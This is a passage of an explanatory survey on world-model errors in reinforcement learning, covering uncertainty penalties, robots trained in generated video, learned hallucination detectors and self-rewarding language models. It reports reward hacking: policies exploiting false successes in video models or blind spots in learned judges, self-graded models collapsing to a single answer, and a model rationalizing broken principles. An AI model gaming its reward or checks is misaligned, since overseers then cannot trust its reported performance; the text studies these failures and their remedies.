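The penalty keeps the predicted value from exceeding the true value, whichever policy the search picks, as long as u is at least as large as the share of probability that the model misplaces. Landing in the wrong state can change the total of later rewards by at most r_max/(1−γ), so the error at one step can inflate the predicted value by at most γ·u·r_max/(1−γ). Setting λ = γ·r_max/(1−γ) subtracts that amount at every step.

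Yu and colleagues also show that the resulting policy's return is at least that of any other policy, minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur in the model. The agent is therefore guaranteed a high return if some good policy stays where the model is accurate. The guarantee is weak when the only good policies lead to situations that the training data barely covers, and the agent may not find them.

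With γ = 0.99 and a largest reward of 1, the theoretical λ is 99. An error of 1% would then subtract 0.99 from the step's reward, almost as much as the largest reward possible. Yu and colleagues tune λ instead, and their u has no guarantee either. They set u to the largest standard deviation that any model in the ensemble predicts for the outcome. Other versions of u measure how much the models disagree. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, still gives r − λu as the generic formula.

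Suppose the robot arm has two ways to release a cup, and each plan has the following predicted reward and total uncertainty:

| Release | Predicted reward | u | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the shelf | 8 | 0.5 | 7.75 | 7.5 |
| Half over the edge | 10 | 3 | 8.5 | 7 |

The arm releases the cup half over the edge with no penalty or with λ = 0.5, but chooses the middle of the shelf with λ = 1. The choice changes at λ = 0.8, where the extra penalty of 2.5λ equals the two-point advantage in predicted reward. Like other self-checks, the penalty misses errors that all the models share, whatever the value of λ.

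MOPO scored higher than MBPO, which has no penalty, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated walking and running robots. On the other set, a mixture of expert and mediocre hopping, the penalty lowered the average score from 56 to 24, on a scale where 100 is expert performance. MBPO's results on that set varied widely between runs, but both methods averaged far below the 112 scored by simply imitating the recorded actions.

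An agent trained with the penalty can still learn behaviour that isn't in the recordings. MOPO trained the four-legged robot to run at a 30-degree angle, using recordings of it learning to run straight ahead. MOPO's return was 2,531, compared with 2,312 for the best recorded episode and 14 for MBPO.

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) used a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. Four models predict the next state, and if any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the rollout moves to a state called HALT. The agent can't leave HALT and receives a negative reward at every step there. If u in the cup example measured disagreement and the threshold were 2, the release over the edge would end in HALT however high its predicted reward. Under MOPO, a large enough predicted reward would still outweigh the penalty.

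Learning was stable with the cut-off, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never substantially exceeded its real value. Without the cut-off, performance on three of the four simulated robots could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement. MOReL scored 109 on the hopping data where MOPO scored 24.

Pessimism makes the agent depend on good recordings of behaviour. MOReL's Hopper policy scored 3,642 when it learned from a partly trained robot's behaviour and 2,354 when it learned from random behaviour.

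Both designs remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) applies a MOPO-style penalty to policies for real robots. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts that enter unfamiliar regions, much as MOReL does, but assigns zero reward afterwards instead of a large negative one.

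### When the rollouts are at fault

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested whether model error is what makes offline agents fail by replacing the learned model with the true dynamics. All the existing methods failed, which the paper attributes to cutting rollouts short.

When a rollout stops early, the algorithm needs an estimate of the reward still to come. Suppose rollouts start from recorded states and last two steps, in which the arm lifts a cup from the table and then rests it on a narrow rim. If rollouts reach the rim only on their last step, none continues from there, so nothing corrects the estimate for that state.

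Say the estimate is 8 and the true value is 0. With γ = 0.9 and no reward along the way, the cup in the gripper appears to be worth 7.2 and the cup on the table 6.5. The policy learns to head for the rim, even though every predicted movement is correct. An agent that kept practising could try the rim and discover the mistake, but an offline agent can't.

The paper argues that uncertainty penalties had been fixing this problem by accident. A state at the edge of reach tends to be far from the recordings, so a penalty for uncertainty also lowers its inflated value. A perfect model leaves no uncertainty to penalize, so this protection disappears, and improving the model could make such an agent worse. The paper's alternative, RAVL, addresses the edge-of-reach states directly, needs no estimate of model uncertainty, and doesn't fail under the true dynamics.

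This changes how to read MOPO's results, because comparing scores with and without the penalty doesn't show which error the penalty removed. It doesn't account for the earlier cases, because the search in Take Cover counted survival time over whole episodes and ME-TRPO's objective added up the rewards of complete rollouts. Neither depended on an estimate of rewards after the end. But an audit that tests only the predicted movements would find nothing wrong with the arm that heads for the rim, so it would also have to test the value estimates.

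Planners can have a similar fault. Vesessook and Yang, in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, studied planners that score the state at the end of a long plan but carry out only the first part before planning again. The score is then for a state beyond the actions the planner carries out, which can make a good model look bad. Scoring the state at the end of the executed part repaired performance on two tasks.

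### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

DreamerV3 starts short rollouts from recorded experience, as MBPO does, but has no penalty for uncertainty. *When the World Model Lies* (Khassanov, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports a large gap between DreamerV3's imagined and real rewards on AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to get through a maze with almost no reward to guide it. After 500,000 steps, the average imagined reward was 1.50, which was 50 times the average of 0.030 in stored real experience. The agent's return in evaluation stayed below 0.05.

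The ratio is less informative than it looks because the real reward is close to zero. It was already 50 after 100,000 steps, when the two averages were 0.10 and 0.002. The difference between the averages is a better measure. It grew from about 0.1 to 1.47, but stayed below 0.05 in a version of the maze with frequent rewards, which supports Khassanov's view that scarce rewards are the cause.

Khassanov also proposes a warning sign based on a quantity DreamerV3 tracks, the difference between its predicted state and the state it infers once the next image arrives. This difference shrank about 50,000 steps before the gap in rewards opened. The correlation was −0.91, but both quantities change steadily during training, so the correlation is weak evidence that one predicts the other. The figures do show that a model can appear more consistent with its observations while its imagined rewards become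 less realistic.

One of the preprint's three proposed remedies trains five reward heads and penalizes their disagreement, an approach similar to MOPO's. Khassanov projects, but has not measured, a 14-fold reduction in the gap from all three remedies together.

In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested an ensemble in DreamerV3. They trained five small networks to predict the code of the next image and used the variance of the networks' predictions as u. In an example they give, the true and predicted rewards differ by 0.12 in the first imagined frame and by 1.30 in the seventh.

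Their agent adds a multiple of u to the reward, whereas MOPO subtracts one. This encourages the agent to visit states where the model is still uncertain, which makes sense because it can collect real data there. A filter protects the policy from the model's mistakes. It flags an imagined state if u is more than two standard deviations above the recent average for that step of a rollout, and it discards the rollout if at least a quarter of its states are flagged. Because uncertainty normally rises along a rollout, a single threshold for all steps would penalize useful exploration, and using one gave worse results in their tests.

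On a simulated motorway, the agent drove 502 metres on average, compared with 391 for DreamerV3. Exploration and filtering each helped on their own. However, its average crash intensity was higher, at 3,064 compared with 2,449. On six robot-control tasks, the average score rose from 457 to 608, though Liu and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which DreamerV3 does poorly with images.

The filter compares each rollout with other recent ones, so it could miss all of them gradually drifting into unfamiliar states. Its signal, ensemble disagreement, has worked well on low-dimensional robot states, but *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) questions whether it is as reliable in Dreamer's compressed states.

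Dreamer 4 learns only from recordings, but its skills carried over to the real game, unlike those of the low-temperature policies in Take Cover. However, its success rates in the real game don't show how much its world model overestimated the policy's returns.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, studied a model's false predictions more directly. Their model follows Dreamer 4's design and training recipe, using 427 hours of data from 210 control tasks, according to their *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*. They conclude that hallucination is fundamentally a problem of data coverage. Kurutach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with far smaller models in 2018. Hansen and Wang also found that the signals that detect hallucinations can help reduce them.

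## Robots trained inside generated video

Hallucinated predictions do more harm when a robot learns from them. Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output motor commands. Engineers usually train them to imitate human demonstrations. Reinforcement learning can improve them further, but on a real arm it takes many attempts, and a person has to reset the scene after each one. Several research groups therefore let the policy practise inside a video model, which generates what the camera would show.

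Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe a system of this kind, the predecessor of *WoVR+*. It works in five steps:

1. Run the base policy in the real environment and record its attempts, including failures. Train the video model on these recordings to predict the next frames from recent frames and the robot's actions.
2. Show the policy a starting image. It outputs a short sequence of actions.
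3. Let the video model generate the frames that should follow. The policy chooses its next actions from the newest frames, and the cycle repeats.
4. Run an image classifier on the generated frames to estimate the probability that the task is complete. The reward is 1 if that probability is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
5. Update the policy to make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

The last step uses a method called group relative policy optimization. It runs a group of rollouts of the same task and scores each against the others. A common form of the score, called the advantage, is

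$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

where R_i is the reward of rollout i. A positive advantage makes the actions in that rollout more likely.

Suppose the arm practises putting the cup on the shelf in eight rollouts. It places the cup properly in one, releases it half over the edge in another, and drops it in the other six. If the video model shows the overhanging cup staying put, the classifier detects a cup on the shelf, and that rollout gets a reward of 1, as does the proper one. Each has an advantage of 1.62, so the update encourages the bad release as strongly as the good one. If the arm never places the cup properly, the false success is the only success and its advantage rises to 2.47. False successes therefore have the most influence on tasks the policy can barely do.

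WoVR counts a rollout only up to the first success the classifier detects, so one bad frame can be enough to make a failed rollout count as a success. It also divides each rollout's contribution by the number of steps counted, so a step leading to an early false success gets more weight than a step leading to a later, real one.

### Why the errors grow

As in other world models, errors accumulate because each prediction becomes input for the next. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by replaying the actions from 200 recordings held out of training. A standard measure of visual difference, on which lower is better, rose from 0.047 over 128 frames to 0.063 over 256 and 0.091 over 512.

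They limit this drift by always giving the model the episode's first real frame along with the most recent ones. They also add a little noise to the recent frames during training so that the model learns to cope with imperfect input. Without the first frame, the difference over 512 frames rose from 0.091 to 0.133 on one group of tasks.

The world model's errors also grow as training moves the policy away from the recorded behaviour, as happened with the simulated swimmer that Kurutach and colleagues trained. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that success in the generated video kept rising while success in the real environment lagged behind.

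### WoVR's two remedies

WoVR starts some rollouts from recorded frames just before the point where the base policy tends to fail, which the researchers roughly identify for each task. The world model then has to generate only the critical part of the task. MBPO similarly starts its short rollouts from real states.

The other remedy is to retrain the video model on recordings of the changed policy. In the main experiments, the researchers first trained the model on 1,500 recordings of the base policy and improved the policy inside it. They then recorded 1,000 attempts by the improved policy, retrained the model with them, and resumed training the policy inside the model.

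They tested this on LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, with its simulator standing in for the real environment. They mainly compared it with WMPO, an earlier method that also trains robots in generated video but, in this test, trained its video model only once. Every method that used reinforcement learning was limited to 2,500 attempts in the simulator for each of the four groups of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

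| Training method | One demonstration per task | Long tasks, one demonstration | All demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5 | 13.8 | 88.1 |
| Reinforcement learning without a video model | 44.6 | 14.6 | 89.7 |
| WMPO | 50.9 | 13.8 | 92.4 |
| WoVR | 69.5 | 35.8 | 96.0 |

With so few real attempts, practising in generated video worked better than using those attempts directly. WMPO's lack of progress on the long tasks is consistent with the explanation that errors accumulate.

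The two remedies explain only part of WoVR's gain. On two groups of tasks, the base policy averaged 50.0% and the full method 82.5%. When the researchers trained the video model only on 2,500 recordings of the base policy, the average was still 77.5%, so the newer recordings added 5 points. When they kept the retraining but started every rollout from the beginning of the task, the average was 79.7%.

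The improvement carried over to physical robots, with 30 trials per task. Average success on three tasks rose from 51% to 80% on a Franka arm, compared with 64.5% for WMPO. On the less precise AgileX Piper arm, it rose from 15.5% to 29%, compared with 19% for WMPO.

*WoVR+* extends the method to policies that use several cameras and to tasks with several stages. It starts practice at the beginning of each stage and gives each stage its own reward, so the video model never has to generate the whole task. To explore, the policy varies neighbouring actions together, because independent random changes to each action make the arm jitter, which worsens the video model's predictions. Success at packaging a phone, a four-stage task, rose from 30% to 75%.

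### Near misses that look like successes

Some false successes have a simpler cause than accumulated error. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that video models often show a successful grasp when the recorded actions narrowly missed the object. Most robot recordings come from imitation-learning datasets, which consist mainly of successes, so a model trained on them has few examples of a gripper closing just beside a cup.

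To fix this, they also trained on near misses. They first trained a video model on 35,000 simulated recordings of both successes and failures, then adapted it to each new task with about 50 successes and 50 near misses. The model also has a reward head, which learns to predict success from the same internal features that produce the video.

To test the model, Liu, Bai and colleagues replayed recorded actions in it and checked whether the generated video ended in the same outcome as the recording. The outcomes matched in 90% to 92% of cases on two simulated tasks and one real one. The rates were 60%, 66% and 54% when the task-specific training data contained no near misses, the last barely above the 50% expected from random guessing. Removing the reward head also lowered the rates, to between 68% and 80%, which suggests that learning to predict success made the video more accurate.

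These rates don't distinguish false successes from false failures, although a policy can exploit only the false successes. Even the improved model produced some false successes. After the first round of practice at pushing a cube into a dustpan, the policy moved the gripper in front of the cube. The video model had misjudged the spatial details of this movement, and the researchers describe the result as reward hacking.

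They recorded the new policy's real attempts, added them to the training data, and repeated the process, starting again from the original policy. Across 30 physical trials, success at pushing the cube was 27% before practice, 40% after the first round and 53% after the second. On a task with a cup, it was 13%, 37% and 50%. Average success therefore rose after the first round even though the policy had learned to exploit the model, a new kind of failure that took real attempts to correct.

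### A separate detector for unreliable footage

Retraining corrects errors after the policy has found them, but a detector could reduce their influence during practice. *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector that scores each eight-frame clip from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less reliable footage. The detector's inputs are the clip, the robot's actions, the current image and the first image of the episode.

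To get training targets, they gave the video model actions from real recordings, both successful and failed, and compared the generated clips with what had happened. Three measures compare the clip with the real footage: the similarity of visual features, the agreement in depth, and the agreement in motion. The fourth rates the image quality of the clip alone. After rescaling each measure q to run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, the target is

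$$h^* = 1 - \tfrac{1}{4}(q_1+q_2+q_3+q_4)$$

The detector learns to predict this number without the real footage, which doesn't exist for an imagined rollout. During practice, the reward R for a clip becomes

$$\hat R = (1-\alpha H)\,R$$

where H is the detector's score and α sets the size of the cut. With α = 0.3, the value used for the main benchmark results, even a clip with the worst possible score keeps 70% of its reward.

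In the cup example, suppose both successes occur in the same clip of their rollouts. The detector gives the proper placement a score of 0.1 and the half-over release a score of 0.8. With α = 0.3, their rewards are 0.97 and 0.76, and their advantages are 1.86 and 1.34. The update still encourages the half-over release, but less than the proper placement. With α = 1, the advantages are 2.41 and 0.20.

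If the bad release is the only success in its group, cutting its reward doesn't change its advantage unless the cut removes the reward entirely. The advantage formula divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks by the same factor as the reward, so the advantage stays at 2.47. This makes the method weakest where false successes have the most influence. MOPO subtracts its ensemble penalty from the reward, so an unreliable success can score worse than an ordinary failure. HaWMPO's cut can't do this because it can only lower the reward to zero, which is what a failure already gets.

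Chen and colleagues tested the method on three groups of LIBERO tasks, starting from one demonstration per task. The table gives success rates in per cent after 200 training steps. "Without detector" is their version of WoVR, which trains the video model once and doesn't update it.

| Tasks | Imitation only | WMPO | Without detector | HaWMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 61.5 | 67.8 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
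| Goal | 48.2 | 54.6 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Object | 36.3 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 52.2 |
| Average | 48.7 | 56.8 | 60.9 | 63.7 |

Most of the detector's benefit came from the Spatial tasks, and it slightly lowered success on the Goal tasks. With α = 1, success on the Goal tasks rose to 66.2%, but α = 0.3 worked better on the other two groups. A designer would need results from the actual environment to know which value to use.

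The two papers' absolute results aren't comparable. Without retraining, WoVR scored about 77% on the Object tasks in its own paper but 49.6% in this one, so the lack of retraining can't explain the difference.

On a physical G1 robot, the policy trained with the detector put a tissue in a box in 17 of 20 trials and headphones on a stand in 15 of 20. The counts were 16 and 13 with WoVR, and 15 and 12 with the original policy. The detector's advantage over WoVR is three successes across 40 trials each, too few to rule out chance.

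Chen and colleagues also tested the detector against human judgment. Annotators marked 18 of 50 generated clips from LIBERO as hallucinated, leaving 32 sound clips. The detector scored the hallucinated clip higher in about 94% of the 576 possible pairs of one hallucinated and one sound clip (95% confidence interval 86% to 99%). Feature similarity alone reached 91%, but it requires comparison with the real footage.

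Image quality alone scored only 31%, worse than guessing, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better than those without hallucinations. Yet image quality makes up a quarter of the detector's training target. The detector still agreed well with human judgement, but a target without image quality might have worked better.

A high score on this test doesn't guarantee that the detector catches near misses. The training target measures how far a whole clip departs from reality, and a gripper that closes a few millimetres from a cup may barely change the image. The 50 clips also came with matching real footage, so they don't show how the detector performs on the unfamiliar movements a policy discovers during practice.

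### Splitting the check into two easier questions

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Action Verifier* that a check based on a model's own uncertainty, or on disagreement between several models, has the same blind spots as the model or models it checks. Its error estimates are least reliable where data is scarce, which is where a check is most useful.

They divide the check using Bayes' rule. For a current state s, an action a and a next state s′,

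$$p(s' \mid s,a) \;\propto\; p(s' \mid s)\; p(a \mid s,s')$$

The first factor measures whether the next state is a plausible successor to the current one, whatever the robot did. A model can learn this from ordinary video, which is far more plentiful than recordings labeled with robot actions. The second measures whether the action fits the change between the two states. An inverse model estimates this by inferring the action from the states before and after. It can ignore most of the scene, since moving a cup usually leaves the rest of the shelf as it was.

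For a simplified case with linear dynamics and normally distributed noise, the paper proves that the forward model's average squared error is at least the following multiple of the inverse model's, once both are expressed as errors in the next state:

$$\frac{d_s+d_a}{2d_z}\cdot\frac{d_s}{d_a}\cdot\left(\frac{\sigma_s}{\lambda\sigma_a}\right)^2\cdot\frac{n-2d_z-1}{n-(d_s+d_a)-1}$$

Here d_s, d_a and d_z are the dimensions of the whole state, the action, and the part of the state that reveals the action. n is the number of training examples, σ_s and σ_a are the noise in the next state and in recovering the action, and λ is the largest factor by which the next state can magnify an error in the action. With d_s = 50, d_a = d_z = 5, n = 100 and σ_s = λσ_a, the multiple is 111. With 1,000 examples it falls to 58, so the advantage is greatest when data are scarce.

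The system uses these parts to decide which data to collect. A generator trained on video produces several plausible futures, and the inverse model infers an action that should lead to each. The world model then predicts the result of each action. The robot carries out the action whose predicted result differs most from its proposed future, and the system trains on what happens. The world model is used last because it is the least reliable part, and its bad predictions would otherwise cause errors in the inverse model.

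Across nine simulated tasks, world models trained this way needed about half as much data as those trained with other data selection methods, and policies that used them improved by over 22%. The paper doesn't use the check to reduce rewards, and it doesn't test the check on a physical robot.

The check is more independent than ensemble disagreement, but not fully independent, because the inverse model learns from the same action recordings as the world model and gaps in those recordings affect both. A near miss that the video shows as a successful grasp could also pass both tests, because a gripper holding a cup is a plausible future and the action that would have grasped it may differ by only a few millimetres from the one the robot took.

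### Predicted success and real success

The most direct check on a video model is to compare the success it predicts with success on real robots. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), using a version of the video generator Veo 2 that they adapted to robot actions. They ran eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, both in generated video and in reality. The whole study used more than 1,600 real trials.

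The model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear relationship with the real ones. It also predicted which changes to a scene would most reduce the best policy's success. Extra objects on the table mattered least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to handle most. Across these conditions, the correlation between predicted and real success was 0.86.

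The predicted success rates were lower than the real ones, whereas WoVR's imagined success exceeded its real success. One likely reason is that the DeepMind policies had not been trained inside the video model. Their training had therefore not favored movements that the model wrongly shows as successes, so the model's errors could just as easily make a successful attempt look like a failure. Accurate rankings of such policies are therefore weak evidence that the model would correctly rank a policy trained to score well in it.

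The study has other limits. Each rollout lasted eight seconds, and people judged the generated videos. The model simulated contact between the gripper and small objects poorly, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

The model also helped find dangerous behaviour. In one generated scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it. Choromanski and colleagues recreated these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Testers can check for a specific accident that the model predicts, but its prediction that nothing will go wrong could be an error.

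Automatic judges add another source of error. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, describes a test of the same judge on recorded and generated video of the same tasks. The judge's accuracy differed by eight points between the two, and the developers of that system, GE-Sim 2.0, attribute the difference to flaws in the generated footage. The survey also lists WorldEval and WorldGym, which rank policies using generated video although their judges' errors on such video have not been measured.

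### Whether a policy could learn to satisfy the detector

HaWMPO's detector affects the reward, so the policy can increase its reward by lowering the detector's score. It can do this by staying where the video model is accurate, as intended, or by finding false footage that the detector misses. The detector doesn't change while the policy trains, so any false footage it misses at the start would still go undetected later.

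With α = 0.3, the incentive to fool the detector is fairly small. Turning a failure into a false success raises the reward from 0 to at least 0.7, while lowering the detector's score from 1 to 0 adds only another 0.3. Raising α would discourage false successes more but also make a blind spot in the detector more valuable.

In their survey, Wan and colleagues conclude that robotics researchers have barely studied how far a policy can be optimized against a learned judge before the judge's scores stop reflecting performance on the task. Average accuracy may be enough for comparing finished policies, but a judge used as a training reward has to meet a stricter standard because training pushes the policy toward cases the judge gets wrong. The survey cites work on language models in which a weak judge's scores showed gains that an independent panel didn't confirm, and the discrepancy widened as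 training went on.

They propose testing for this with a panel of judges that the policy never trained against. The test compares the improvement according to the panel with the improvement according to the training judge:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{training}}}$$

If the success rate rises from 40% to 80% according to the training judge but from 40% to 50% according to the panel, the ratio is 0.25, so the panel confirms only a quarter of the improvement.

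For a policy trained in generated video, the panel of judges would have to watch real attempts. If the video model wrongly shows a cup staying on the shelf when it is placed half over the edge, every judge that watches the video will see a cup on a shelf, even if the judges are independent of one another. Comparing the video with a real robot carrying out the same actions would expose the error.

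Wan and colleagues also recommend measuring a judge's error on rollouts from the start and end of training, with people labelling both sets the same way. For HaWMPO, this would mean repeating the 50-clip test on the movements the policy had learned after its 200 training steps.

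## When the objective shapes the model's beliefs

Most of the false successes in generated video arose by accident from missing data. By contrast, the objective itself helps cause an objective-favouring error and biases it towards higher scores.

One way to distinguish an accidental error from one that favours the objective is to imagine reversing the objective. Suppose a robot's model wrongly predicts that a cup released half over the edge of a shelf will stay put, and the designer then starts rewarding the arm for knocking cups down. An accidental error would remain the same, but an error that favours the objective would change direction, making the model too ready to predict a fall.

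Narrowing the search doesn't remove overestimation when the model's errors favour the objective, because even a plan drawn at random looks too good on average. Accidental errors that average zero, by contrast, inflate the estimated value only of plans that a search selects.

### Planning as if success were certain

Some methods choose actions by inference. The agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which actions would probably have led to that success. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) counts a step with reward r as a success with probability e^r. This requires every reward to be zero or negative, but subtracting a constant from all of them ensures that without changing the problem.

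Assuming success changes what the agent expects to happen as well as what it does. Take a lottery ticket that wins with probability 0.1. A win has a reward of 0 and a loss has a reward of −10, so the probability of success is 1 after a win and 0.000045 after a loss. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a win given success is

$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.000045} \approx 0.9996$$

The agent therefore plans as if the ticket were almost certain to win. In Levine's formula, the value of an action is

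$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[e^{V(s')}\right]$$

where V is the value of the next state. The ticket comes out at −2.3, although its average reward is −9. An agent using this formula would buy the ticket even if it could have a certain reward of −5 instead.

The model's record of how often tickets win is still correct. The error arises when the planner conditions on success, so comparing the model's ordinary predictions with real draws would not reveal it. An audit would have to check the probabilities used in planning.

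The size of the error depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer divides them all by 10, the assumed chance of winning falls to 23% and the agent takes the safe option. When every action has only one possible outcome, there is no error.

Levine corrects this by holding the dynamics fixed, so that assuming success can change the policy but not the odds. The formula then uses the ordinary average of V, and the ticket is worth −9. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same correction and calls the optimism an artefact of exact inference.

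### Training the model to help the policy succeed

Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, made the optimism deliberate. Designers usually train a world model for accuracy and a policy for reward, and a more accurate model doesn't always produce a better policy. Eysenbach and colleagues instead trained both to maximize the same quantity, the total in imagined rollouts of

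$$\tilde r = (1-\gamma)\log r + \log\frac{p}{q} - (1-\gamma)\log(1-\gamma)$$

where r is the ordinary reward, which must be positive, and p and q are the probabilities that the real environment and the model give to the next state. The middle term is negative when the model makes an outcome more likely than it really is, so the policy loses reward by relying on that outcome. They prove that this total never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true value, whatever the model predicts.

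The model that maximizes this total is optimistic. It multiplies the probability of each course of events by the reward that would follow, then rescales the results to sum to one. If a ticket pays 9 with probability 0.1 and 1 otherwise, both products are 0.9, so the model gives a win a probability of 50%. With the ordinary reward, the ticket appears to be worth 5, but its true expected value is 1.8. With γ = 0, the modified reward is log 1.8 for either outcome, which cancels the optimism exactly. In longer tasks, the modified reward gives only a lower limit on the true value.

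The learned models showed this optimistic bias. In a 10-by-10 grid where random drift was equally likely to push the agent in any direction, the model predicted drift towards the goal. The agent solved the real task faster than one that learned from a perfect model, which Eysenbach and colleagues attribute to this optimism. In a simulated pushing task, the model predicted that a puck would slide towards the robot arm before the arm had touched it.

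In practice the real probability p is unknown, so a classifier trained to tell real transitions from imagined ones estimates the correction. On the simulated robots, this correction discouraged exploration and worsened performance. The researchers therefore dropped it and trained the policy on the ordinary reward inside the optimistic model, although under their theory this combination overestimates returns. The agent still matched MBPO on three locomotion tasks and outperformed it on four manipulation tasks. It kept collecting real data, which could correct a plan that relied on good luck.

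These results show that training a world model for reward can make it optimistic. Ordinary world models may not share this bias, since most methods fit the model to recorded data. Learning to predict rewards, as DreamerV3 does, doesn't create similar pressure by itself, because training penalizes overestimates as much as underestimates.

### Experience the agent never collects

A model trained only for accuracy can still make mistakes if the objective determines what data it receives. Those mistakes can persist, as one did for the arm that never tried the upper shelf.

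Suppose a robot arm has a familiar grip that works 60% of the time. It tries a new grip three times, and from then on it uses whichever grip has the better record. If the new grip works 80% of the time, it still has a 10% chance of failing at least twice in those three tries. The arm then abandons it and never corrects the low estimate. If the new grip works only 50% of the time, it has an even chance of succeeding at least twice. The arm then adopts it, but continued use reveals the true rate.

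So the agent tends to correct its overestimates and keep its underestimates. The remaining errors make its current habit look better than the alternatives, but they don't inflate the habit's predicted value.

The model overestimates how well the current plan works when the missing evidence would show that plan failing. Suppose a robot arm earns a reward for each cup it places on a shelf, and it turns to the next cup as soon as it lets go. Cups released half over the edge fall a few seconds later, when the camera is pointing elsewhere. Every recording ends with a cup on the shelf, so retraining on these recordings trains the model to predict that cups released this way stay there. The arm doesn't need to tamper with the model deliberately for this to happen, because the objective rewards it for moving on quickly, before the camera can record the falls.

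*World-VLA-Loop* provides the closest demonstration: recordings with few near misses led to false successes, though people had selected those recordings. An agent pursuing reward would plausibly skew its own recordings in the same way. This is an inference, based on the fact that the model learns from recordings in the same way whoever selected them.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

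The link between belief and reward is most direct when a model grades its own answers. The clearest experiments use language models solving mathematics problems. These models aren't predicting the results of actions, but researchers can check the rewards they give themselves against the correct answers.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Attempts that matched this answer earned a reward of 1, and the others earned 0. The model trained on these rewards before moving on to new problems.

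At first, this roughly doubled accuracy on competition problems held out of training. With two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched that of training on correct answers. With the third, a harder collection called DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the self-assigned reward jumped. After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which maximized its agreement with itself.

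Majority voting helps when the model is usually right. If only two answers are possible and each attempt is correct with probability 0.6, the majority of 32 attempts is correct about 87% of the time, with ties broken at random. If each attempt is correct with probability 0.4, the majority is wrong about 87% of the time, and training reinforces the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a problem towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

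Giving every problem the same answer is a more extreme failure than settling on a wrong answer to one problem. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found a similar collapse, where models consistently put an incorrect answer in the final-answer box. Their written reasoning remained largely structured, and they performed about as well as before on other tasks, so a check on the reasoning's style or on unrelated skills could miss the collapse.

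Keeping the grader separate from the model in training helped. When Shafayat and colleagues took the majority answers from a fixed copy of the original model, training remained stable and reached similar accuracy. The fixed answers could still be wrong, but the model could no longer raise its score by changing them. Stopping training early also worked, and a small independent audit, using correct answers for 1% of the problems, was enough to find the right moment to stop.

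Encouraging varied answers is less effective as a correction. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a model choosing among n answers. The reward for an answer is the chance that another attempt agrees, and a term of strength c pulls all the probabilities towards equality. If c is below 1/n, the model almost always commits to the answer that was most probable at the start. If c is above n/(4(n−1)), the probabilities become equal. Between these limits, which are 0.10 and 0.28 for ten answers, the result depends on the starting probabilities.

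They also prove that encouragement that treats all answers alike never changes their order, so it can keep a correct answer from disappearing but can't move it ahead of a wrong majority answer. In a test on 500 mathematics problems, a bonus for rare answers prevented collapse and made it more likely that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but it lowered the accuracy of a single attempt. Something other than the vote still has to pick out the correct answer. Even a reliable checker can't choose that answer once it has disappeared from the attempts, just as the arm can't learn about a grip it no longer tries.

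The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) similarly concludes that other safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. The collapse is well demonstrated, but we can only infer that a robot's world model would collapse the same way if it trained on outcomes it had judged itself, because real camera images would supply corrections that these experiments lacked.

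### Reasoning towards a trained conclusion

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and training that rewards only the answer can still affect the reasoning. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied motivated reasoning, which means arguing towards a desired conclusion by stressing the points in its favour and playing down the rest.

Researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, in five settings. In one, it learned to comply with harmful requests. In the other four, it learned to prefer safe options, risky options, immediate rewards or delayed rewards. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite behaviour. As training progressed, the model broke the principles more often and increasingly twisted them in its reasoning to justify its choices.

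In one case, the principles favoured the greatest long-term benefit, but the model recommended the smaller, immediate reward. It played down the larger one by suggesting "I may not even need it in a year". The slant affected the model's prediction as well as its reading of a rule.

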